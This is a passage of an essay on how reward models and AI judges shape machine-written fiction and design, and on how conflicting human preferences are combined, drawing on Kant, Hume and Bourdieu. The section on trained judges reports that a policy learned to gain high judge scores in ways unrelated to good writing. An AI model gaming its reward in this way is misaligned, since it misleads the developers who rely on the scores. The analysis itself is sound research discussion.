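A simplified calculation shows what training could do with such a preference. Suppose a judge favours some device 52.4% of the time when two drafts are otherwise equal, and a draft's reward is its win rate. Whichever draft it meets, adding the device raises a draft's chance of winning by 0.024. If each update multiplies the odds that a draft contains the device by a constant factor, then

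odds after n updates = starting odds × e^(0.024 × s × n)

where s is the size of each step. If 1% of drafts contain the device at first, it takes as many updates to reach 50% as it then takes to get from 50% to 99%. A preference half as strong would need twice as many updates but would end in the same place. The strength of the preference affects only how quickly the habit forms, unless training stops early or the KL penalty holds the policy back.

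Llama's two versions share their pretraining, so the difference in their vocabulary comes from post-training. But post-training also included learning from example answers, and the study's participants were not the people whose choices trained Llama. The study therefore makes it plausible that raters caused this difference, but does not prove it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a playful style in its optional "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found that the reward favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same tasks. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions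 of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI attributes this to later training on model-written answers, and it found many of the creature words in GPT-5.5's training examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI compared scores within the same task, which gives better evidence about a reward than comparing finished models. But it removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown.

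### Why a judge doesn't tire of a device

OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. Repetition caused the trouble. Suppose a striking metaphor gives a reader one point of pleasure the first time, and each earlier encounter takes away 0.2 points. The sixth encounter adds nothing, and later ones annoy the reader. Over 20 stories, the reader's total would peak at 3 points if five or six stories used the metaphor, and would be −18 if all 20 did. A judge that reads each story separately would give the metaphor a point every time, so training would push the policy towards the outcome this reader likes least.

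A judge can detect a stylistic device that appears in every paragraph of a text, and a rubric can penalise this, but the judge can't detect that the same device appeared in the last thousand texts. Comparing drafts for the same request doesn't help, because once every draft contains the device, none gains an advantage from it, and an occasional draft without it still tends to lose. Human raters who read hundreds of answers might tire of the device and start to mark it down, but a judge model usually begins each comparison with no memory of the others.

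The discriminator reward that Damani and colleagues used is less vulnerable, because it falls when the policy uses a feature more often than people do.

### Training judges on a known standard

Nobody can define good writing exactly, so it is hard to measure how far training has strayed from it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller judges based on Qwen3 models.

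Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason in writing first, in most cases by imitating the gold standard's reasoning. The team used the judges to train policies with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, then had both the training judge and the gold standard score the results.

The non-reasoning judges' scores rose during training until most policies received the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold standard before policy training (1 is perfect) and what happened afterwards.

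| Training judge | Agreement | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell as training continued |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 0.897 | Fell as training continued |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.893 | Kept rising |

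Agreement beforehand did not predict which judges would work in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, and the one with the lowest succeeded by the study's own measure. A developer who chooses a judge only by its accuracy on a fixed set of texts could therefore pick one that fails in training.

An 8B Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger model, scored 89.2%. On the benchmark's hard general questions, the policy scored only 39.1%. Liu and colleagues read the policy's outputs and found that it had learned to get high scores from judge models in ways that didn't depend on good writing, so the 89.6% is not evidence that it wrote good stories.

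The gold-standard judge was itself a model, gpt-oss-120b, so the rising scores showed only that it rated the policies' outputs more highly. The judges that learned its reasoning seem to have passed its weaknesses, as well as its standards, on to the policies. The experiment isolates the judge's influence because it changed the judges while keeping the starting models and requests the same. But the scoring rules emphasised following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, so the results are only indirect evidence about literary taste.

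### Showy imagery in AI fiction

R1's own fiction is a well-known example of overusing a device. In the post "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger Nostalgebraist criticised its stories for relying on "eyeball kicks", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for flashy, attention-grabbing phrases. Scott Alexander discussed the post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in May 2026, with examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. In one, a jar of a boy's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and coils under the kitchen table.

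The writers Nostalgebraist and Coagulopath noticed that such stories reuse a few images, including echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and often pair something abstract with something physical. One of them says that about ten samples are enough to recognise R1's style on sight. Alexander thinks one of the images he quotes is fine by itself but grates when something similar appears every three sentences.

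Alexander's explanation is that both models probably learned from people with little training, who rated different styles and rewarded shallow tricks that briefly sound literary. He defines bad taste similarly, as the overuse of easy tricks that people naturally like. His account of the training is a conjecture, and DeepSeek's published description contradicts an important part of it.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to supply the preferences for R1's helpfulness reward. V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The requests included creative writing, and the team instructed V3 to consider creativity and novelty where needed. DeepSeek had also trained V3 partly on the model's own verdicts, using its votes as feedback on open-ended questions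 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

People influenced R1 in other ways. Annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples for tasks without a reliable reward. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which reliable reward models are hard to build. Human taste could also have reached R1 through V3's training text. But if a rater's preference for showy images shaped R1's final stage of training, the rater was probably a model.

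The preference reward may not have caused the imagery. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The stage as a whole still greatly affected how other judges rated R1. R1's score on ArenaHard, an earlier version of the benchmark Liu and colleagues used, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while most of its mathematics scores improved only slightly. V3 had judged the preference pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, which may explain part of that rise. DeepSeek would have to compare stories written before and after the same steps to learn whether they also made the imagery showier.

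### What experts mark as slop

People who complain about AI writing often call it "slop", but they use the word in different ways. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. They turned the answers into a list of faults that includes irrelevance, repetition, low information and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then used the list to mark faults in news articles and short answers to search queries.

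The editors often highlighted the same parts of a text. In the news articles, the overlap between pairs of editors ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, where 1 means every highlighted passage overlapped with one of the other editor's. But they barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. The most common faults were structural, meaning repetition or formulaic sentences.

These results describe finished models, so they can't separate a judge's influence from that of pretraining. The editors also marked faults in the articles written by people. Because they read texts individually, they could notice repetition within an article but couldn't measure how often a phrase recurs across thousands of them.

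The study by Shaib and colleagues suggests that an overall verdict of "slop" would make a poor reward, because trained editors give different verdicts on the same text. A reward based on specific passages might work better. But the reasoning models they tested couldn't reliably identify slop, so a developer would first need a better judge.

### Sentences that are hard to read

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty, such as strings of three or more nouns, unusual word pairs and long distances between related words. They also counted phrases in which things do what normally only living beings do, such as "this asymmetry bites". The study covered conversations, coding sessions and essays by 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

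To separate a model's phrasing from its subject matter, the team had another system translate each sentence into Japanese and back, producing a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. Most of the frontier models' text contained more of the difficult constructions than the paraphrases did. Translation tends to make any writer's phrasing more ordinary, so the comparison with human writers also matters. All nine models used unusual word pairs and inanimate subjects with such verbs more often than the human writers did, though the human texts only approximately matched the models' tasks.

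In the Olmo family of open models, the excess over the paraphrases was small or absent in the base model, larger in the version trained to follow instructions and largest in the reasoning version. Something after pretraining therefore seems to have increased it. Clark and colleagues suspect training on mathematics and code rather than judges, because that training rewards correct answers whether or not they read well, and its limits on length favour dense phrasing. Earlier research had found that human feedback tends to reward longer answers, which would discourage dense phrasing.

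They tested this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence could take a longer or a shorter form, for example with or without an optional "that", and people use both depending on the context. Without a KL penalty, every length penalty they tried led the model to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it trained on. The preference also spread to similar constructions it hadn't trained on. This matches the earlier calculation, in which weak and strong preferences lead to the same behavior.

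With neither penalty, the model always used the short form after some training runs and never used it after others. Training can make a habit constant by chance, so a constant habit doesn't prove that the reward favoured it.

The experiment shows that pressure on length can change a model's grammar, but not that this pressure caused the frontier models' difficult sentences. The trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty.

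### Designs that meet the brief but look alike

Sameness is easier to see in visual work. In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) at the design company Kombai had 15 recent models design website and app screens from 160 briefs. The briefs came in pairs that shared a goal, such as a settings page, but were for different products. The team also collected human designs for the same briefs. They scored the difference between two designs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for designs that were less alike.

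| Measure | Models | Human designers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the brief's criteria met | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Difference between designs for two paired briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |

Every model met more than 90% of the criteria, and five met more than the human designers did. But the models' designs were much closer to one another than to the human designs, and they changed far less than the human designs did when the product changed. A model's screens for two unrelated tasks differed by only 0.811, less than the human designs for two related briefs.

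A model can also have a distinctive style but vary it little. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other companies' models, yet changed least between paired briefs.

A reward based on these criteria would already be close to its maximum for all 15 models. It would also give no credit for variety, because the criteria apply to one design at a time. The human figures may somewhat overstate what designers do on their own, since they could adapt other people's ideas from public collections.

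Rusia and colleagues' benchmark includes only finished models, so it can't identify what made the models' designs alike. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, attributes the loss of variety to preference training. Rusia and colleagues describe post-training as the dominant explanation, but also cite recent work that traces the problem to pretraining, which teaches a model to favour likely outputs.

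Damani and colleagues' study of stories provides more direct evidence, because the stories became less varied when the policy was rewarded only for a judge's preference. None of the work covered here includes a comparable test for design. Such a test would train the same starting model with different judges, as Liu and colleagues did, and measure the variety of its designs before and after training.

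## Combining the verdicts of people who disagree

Training needs one reward for each text, so readers' conflicting verdicts have to become a single ranking at some point. The method of combining them affects which readers the policy learns to please, and training can then turn a narrow majority's preference into nearly uniform output.

### One reward for a divided public

Suppose 60% of readers choose plain prose over ornate prose with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose ornate prose with probability 0.9. If a developer pools their choices, plain prose wins this often:

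0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the policy that best balances a reward against the KL penalty. For two styles it becomes

odds of plain prose after training = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

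where β is the weight on the penalty. If the policy starts by writing each style half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 25 to 1, and the policy writes plain prose 96% of the time. With a β of 1 it would do so 58% of the time, the same as the pooled win rate. With a β of 0.01 it would almost never write ornate prose.

GRPO standardises rewards within each group of drafts, so it can discard the size of the gap between them. If the drafts in a group differ only in style and half are plain, a pooled preference of 51% for the plain drafts changes the policy as much as a preference of 99%.

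Because these readers are divided, a policy that nearly always writes plain prose gives four in ten of them a style they dislike. The same policy would not disappoint anyone much if every reader had only a slight preference for plain prose.

### Why pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

With three or more kinds of text, pooling can also change which one wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a reward model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is. They proved that the fitted reward then ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is the chance that a random reader prefers it to a random option:

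Borda(a) = average over all options b of P(a preferred to b)

Comparing an option with itself counts as 1/2.

The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its win rates in the data. Raising an option's score raises every win rate predicted for it, so an option with a larger total in the data must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each text any score.

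Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed an example with three options to show how this can differ from average satisfaction. Here the options are stories, and each reader always chooses the one that satisfies them more.

| Story | Readers' satisfaction | Average | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, experimental | 10 for 60% of readers, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B, conventional and well made | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
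| C, forgettable | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Story A has by far the highest average, and 60% of readers prefer it to each of the others. Yet B gets the highest reward, because 90% of readers prefer B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that a Borda count can produce this result, in which an option that beats every other head to head doesn't win. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these readers puts B about 0.15 above A. If the policy starts out equally likely to write each kind of story and β is 0.1, it would end up writing stories like B about 81% of the time and like A 19%.

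If C makes up more than a quarter of the stories that readers compare, B has the higher Borda count, and otherwise A does. The number of weak drafts in the data can therefore determine which of two better drafts ranks higher. This matters because a language model often writes many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to drafts with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide what makes two drafts similar.

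Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. With enough raters for each pair, A would win both of its contests and come first. In this example, the choice between raw votes and majority labels determines whether the experimental story or the conventional one wins.

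Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if readers' disagreement is equally random for every option, the reward ranks the options in the same order as average satisfaction. Problems arise when some texts divide readers more than others, as experimental fiction probably does. A Borda count then favours work that most readers find acceptable over work that some love and others dislike.

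No method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons like these, because they don't record how strongly people feel. If half the readers love a story and the rest mildly dislike it, the votes split evenly, just as they would if half mildly liked it and the rest hated it. Collecting at least two comparisons from each person, and recording which ones came from the same person, can reveal more under certain assumptions.

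Ratings do record strength of feeling, but people can exaggerate them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. This rater can report 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

### Arrow's theorem and the choice of rule

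A better voting rule can't remove all of these problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too, and that the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that, with three or more options, the only such rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

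Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to avoid dictatorship has to relax independence. The Borda count violates independence because C's presence can decide whether A or B wins. Reward models can also violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can score B above A even if every annotator prefers A.

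Many voting rules remain once the independence requirement is dropped, and they can produce completely different results from the same rankings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. C wins by Borda count. A wins by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. B wins by ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time. The majorities in this example form a cycle, so ranked pairs ignores the narrowest one.

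Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining people's judgements. In one of their proposals, several people rank each set of drafts, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the result trains the reward model. They expect this to be fairer, to miss fewer important considerations and to win wider acceptance. Outsiders could see and criticise the choice of rule, though social choice theory can't determine which rule is right for fiction.

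A judge model hides how people's conflicting preferences were combined. A developer with human votes can count how they split, but a judge that always chooses plain prose gives the same verdict whether nearly all the people who shaped its standard preferred plain prose or only 58% did. Its written reasons may explain the preference without showing how many people share it, and asking it again only measures its consistency. In the 58% case, training on the judge's verdicts would also favour plain prose more strongly than training on the pooled votes, because the verdicts leave out the 42% of votes for ornate prose.

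Written principles don't remove the difficulty of combining conflicting verdicts. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone or something must still resolve conflicts between its principles.

### Separate rewards and predicted disagreement

One remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group of readers. In the plain and ornate example, each group's reward gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2, and a policy trained for one group would almost always write in the style that group prefers. But the developer has to know which groups exist and which one a reader belongs to. Demographic labels are a weak guide to a reader's preferences, and describing a rater's background to an AI judge often failed to bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of people with that background. Splitting the data also leaves fewer ratings for fitting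 each reward, and Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) doesn't use predefined groups. Its goal is a set of reward functions that divide over every pair of texts in the same proportions as the annotators. If 58% of annotators prefer plain prose, 58% of the reward functions should score it higher. Halving the average error takes roughly twice as many reward functions. The developer must still decide how to use the set, perhaps by letting readers choose a policy or by picking one at random for each request.

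Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have one model predict a range of scores for each text. A wide range suggests that people disagree about it. To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variation between texts / (variation between texts + average variation within a text)

They tested this on chatbot answers that people had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness, using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. One version of their model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. The lower r² revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which standard each label used.

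They then scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range. In test cases designed to defeat safety training, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Using the low end with another version of their model reduced this to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Scoring by the low end makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would count against story A, which 40% of readers dislike. A developer could instead use the predicted range to find divisive texts and have people read them.

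### Choosing a jury

A predicted range shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new text. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six professional editors and six lay readers. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and reports the median of those averages.

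They tested the method on toxic comments rather than literary taste. Eighteen online community moderators chose juries whose share of non-White people was 2.9 times that of the original dataset, and whose share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

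The method needs a lot of data. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators whose backgrounds were recorded. A jury of editors would require a similar record of which annotators had professional training. Whoever specifies the jury has considerable power over the result, although others can at least see the choice and propose a different jury.

The jury's ratings still need a rule to combine them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest a family of rules with one adjustable number, α, which controls how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. Any of the three stories can win, depending on the value of α.

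| Rule | Story A | Story B | Story C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average (α = 0) | **6.0** | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0 | **2.7** | 2.0 |
| Least satisfied reader (α = ∞) | 0 | 1.0 | **2.0** |

With an ordinary average, the enthusiasm of story A's admirers outweighs the indifference of the 40% of readers who get nothing from it. Judging each story by its lowest rating selects the forgettable one, because nobody rates it below 2. All of these rules also assume that one reader's 3 means the same as another's, which is doubtful for matters of taste.

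### Serving several tastes at once

A model can reflect more than one verdict. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one adopts a perspective on request, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The next table shows how often readers in the plain and ornate example would get the style they prefer under some of these options.

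| What the policy does | Readers who prefer plain | Readers who prefer ornate | All readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the pooled reward | 96% | 4% | 59% |
| Writes plain prose 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Offers a version in each style | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training a policy to match the spread of tastes serves the minority better than following the majority does, but it pleases fewer readers overall because the policy has no information about who is reading. Offering both versions pleases everyone but requires more reading, which is reasonable for a greeting, though not for a novel. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives. This approach suits contested questions better than stories, because a story can't easily be both plain and ornate.

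Ordinary post-training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after it. The distance also grew for most of the other models they tested. However, these models are old, and the questions concerned opinions rather than taste.

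### Learning one reader's taste

A steerable model can satisfy both groups if readers can describe what they like, but descriptions may not be enough. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each of them choose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and language models. The readers agreed with one another only slightly, and their survey answers were of limited use in predicting their choices.

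Readers' past choices were more informative. A small model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70% accuracy. A model trained on majority votes predicted those votes with 67.7% accuracy, no better than a general language model that had seen none of the data.

These figures don't show that personal models are eight points better, because they measure success at different tasks. With 6,000 choices over 2,000 pairs, each pair had about three readers, so the majority may have depended heavily on who they were. Most pairs also combined unrelated passages, so a personal model could succeed by learning a reader's favourite subjects. A policy's drafts for one request usually share a subject, so predicting a reader's choice between them is probably harder.

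The measured gain is smaller for images. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. For a new user, their predictor finds earlier users who liked similar images and blends what it learned about them. It also uses details such as age and gender.

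| Scorer | Accuracy on a new user's preferences | Accuracy on average preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised predictor | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3, the best general scorer | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |

The personalised predictor beat HPSv3 by 2 points on individual preferences but by only 0.3 points on average preferences, so most of the larger lead probably comes from personalisation rather than any advantage from having trained on images from the same collection. The LAION predictor did barely better than guessing on either measure. In a separate study, users also preferred images optimised for them to images optimised for other people.

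Other systems try to learn a user's standards without training a new model for each person. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) has a judge infer a user's criteria from a few earlier choices. *PREFINE* (2025) generates a rubric for each reader of a story, and *StoryLens* (2026) uses a reward model of readers' preferences to train a policy that rewrites stories. Both story projects use models to estimate whether the reader would be satisfied. *PREFINE*'s win rate differed by 5.6 points between two such judges, so part of any measured improvement may depend on which model simulates the reader.

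Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people encounter and reinforce their existing views. For example, a reader whose first few choices favour plain prose might never see an ornate story that would have changed their mind.

The shortage of data for each person is a more immediate obstacle. Marco and colleagues found individual readers hard to model because many had rated only a few texts. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 people playing through branching AI-written stories. That is about five choices each, a third of the number that gave 70% accuracy in *LiteraryTaste*.

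## Whose judgement ought to count

More data would help a developer predict each reader's verdict, but it wouldn't settle whose verdicts ought to shape the training. Critics, ordinary readers, the user, the user's community and the developer all have some claim to influence it.

Suppose a woman asks a model for a short poem to read at her father's funeral. He drove a bus for thirty years, grew tomatoes and disliked fuss. About sixty people will hear the poem once, and some will be crying. If she gives no further instructions, the model's training will largely determine what kind of poem she gets, and none of the people whose judgement shaped that training knew her father.

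### Liking a poem and calling it good

In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, reprinted from his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguishes the pleasant from the beautiful. A man who calls Canary wine pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant to him, but Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a poem beautiful "for me". Someone who calls a poem beautiful is judging for everyone and demands that others agree, whether or not they have agreed with him before.

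Rewards learned from people's preferences are closer to the remark about wine, because they only predict people's choices from earlier ones. Kant gives a similar example of a host who knows how to please all his guests. People say the host has taste, but Kant replies that the host's rules are only general, like all rules drawn from experience, while a judgement of beauty claims to hold for everyone. *Ogilby, Milton, Canary Wine, and the Red Scorpion* (2013) quotes Kant's question of how one person's pleasure can support such a claim without waiting for other people's assent. But a reward model can't be trained on people's preferences until they have given or refused their assent.

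A developer can ask raters which poem is better instead of which they like more, and raters may sometimes choose the one they enjoy less. A reward fitted to those answers predicts what these raters would call good, but the developer can't use it to check whether they are right. So although a reward can represent liking directly, it can represent goodness only if the developer first accepts somebody's judgement as the standard.

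Developers can easily take that step without noticing. Researchers who treated a high score from the LAION predictor as a mark of quality turned what some people liked into a standard for everyone's images.

### Qualified critics

The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for trusting critics in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepts that beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects. Yet he says that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. He explains such misjudgements by arguing that certain qualities naturally please people, but many people fail to notice them.

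He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

Hume's true judge has five qualities: good sense, a delicate taste that catches small differences, practice in the art, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five, and Hume takes the joint verdict of those who do as the standard of taste. Practice includes rereading a work, because a first reading is hurried and florid beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. The showy images in R1's stories fit that description fairly well, and a judge that reads each draft only once is likely to miss the problem.

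Hume says that whether somebody has good sense, or is free from prejudice, is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do about other facts. This is his reply to an objection he anticipated, that his account seems circular because it identifies good works by the approval of good critics and good critics by their approval of good works.

A developer could collect some of the evidence. It could test delicacy by changing two words in a poem and seeing which raters notice, and prejudice by changing the author's name and seeing whose verdicts change. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping labels changed judge models' choices much more than people's, so the models did worse on Hume's test for prejudice. Comparison is harder to test because deciding which works a critic ought to know itself takes taste, so Hume's reply reduces the circularity without fully removing it.

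The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu raised a different objection in *Distinction*, his study of French tastes. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in *Debunking Taste* that Bourdieu thinks elites use cultural knowledge to recognise one another, and change which knowledge counts once outsiders have learned it. Nguyen's immigrant parents had him educated in classical music so that he could pass. When he reached an expensive university, its cultural elite had moved on to free jazz and obscure house music. If refined taste works like this, critics may agree because they had similar schooling, and their agreement is little evidence of how good the poems are.

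Nguyen points out that the same reasoning discredits popular taste too, because simple, predictable tastes suit companies that profit from repetitive entertainment. Anyone who fully accepted both arguments would have no tastes left to trust. Nguyen suggests using them to question what people dismiss instead of what they love. A listener's narrow upbringing gives him little reason to doubt that Beethoven's late quartets are beautiful, but good reason to doubt his dismissal of rap, whose rhythms take long exposure to hear properly.

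Others reject more of Bourdieu's account. In *Why We Like Things*, the essayist Celine Nguyen (2026) finds it too jaded because it obscures personal reasons for liking things. For example, she orders cardamom pastries because a former girlfriend used to bake them. In *Reckoning with Pierre Bourdieu and Cultural Policy*, Michael Rushton grants that knowledgeable people disagree about particular works, but thinks they ought to be able to agree on principles that separate subtle and original work from the obvious and formulaic.

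C. Thi Nguyen's solution is the most useful of these to a developer, but it is hard to build into a reward. It implies trusting critics' praise more than their dismissals, and in a pairwise comparison a vote for one text always counts against the other. GRPO has the same problem because one draft can have a positive advantage only if another has a negative one. The closest practical equivalent may be to consult critics only about forms they know well.

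A model trained on literary critics' verdicts might write an unrhymed poem for the funeral about an empty driver's seat, without ever mentioning death. A magazine editor would probably prefer that to verses about angels. But Hume expects a critic to judge a work by its purpose and to adopt the situation of its audience, who in this case will hear the poem once, in grief, a few feet from the coffin. A critic who did that might want a simpler poem that mentions the tomatoes. Developers who want this kind of judgement have to tell their critics about the occasion as well as show them the text.

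### The reading public

The blogger Scott Alexander defines bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks, but he doubts that good taste brings people more pleasure. He thinks the best argument for refinement is that connoisseurs say they get a higher pleasure from difficult art than other people get from the tricks. He is sceptical because connoisseurs spend most of their time criticising one another's art, while his small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything.

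He also imagines a superintelligence that finds even the most sophisticated human art crude and admires only a sphere whose subtleties no human can perceive. He asks why an expert's contempt should give people a reason to abandon the art they enjoy if the superintelligence's contempt does not. Someone persuaded by this argument would train a model on what ordinary readers enjoy.

Alexander's comparison assumes that joys differ only in amount. A contributor to the Stanford Humanities Center's website argues that there are many kinds of pleasure with no common measure, which is why people can't rank all their desires consistently. Comfort at a funeral and a toddler's delight in a song may be different kinds of pleasure rather than different amounts of one. This is awkward for Alexander, his opponents, and anyone designing a reward, because a reward has to put both on one scale.

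A more practical worry is that people learn to like what they are exposed to. *Eat, Taste, Know*, an essay on the philosophy of food, asks what it means to say that we "like" foods that manufacturers design to be hyper-palatable. A similar question arises if a model's poems become a large share of the poems people read.

Suppose 58% of readers prefer rhymed consolation to plainer verse, and a developer trains a policy on that preference with a β of 0.1, as in the earlier example of plain and ornate prose. The policy will write rhymed consolation 96% of the time. If readers' preferences move a fifth of the way towards the mix they read, 66% will prefer rhymed consolation when the developer next collects votes. After another round of training, 72% will. The later votes would seem to prove the first policy right, even though it helped produce them.

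The size of that shift is invented, and readers could move the other way, since they also tire of what they see too often. A defender of the public's judgement can add that critics' tastes also adapt to what they are assigned to study, and that an acquired pleasure is still a pleasure. C. Thi Nguyen accepts something like this, since fries still taste good to a man who has been convinced that companies shaped his love of fast food.

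The worry has more force for things readers have never tried. C. Thi Nguyen describes a loop in which people assume some kind of art is worthless, so they never spend the time it takes to find out what is good about it. A developer could weaken the loop by collecting votes from readers who have spent time with both kinds of poem.

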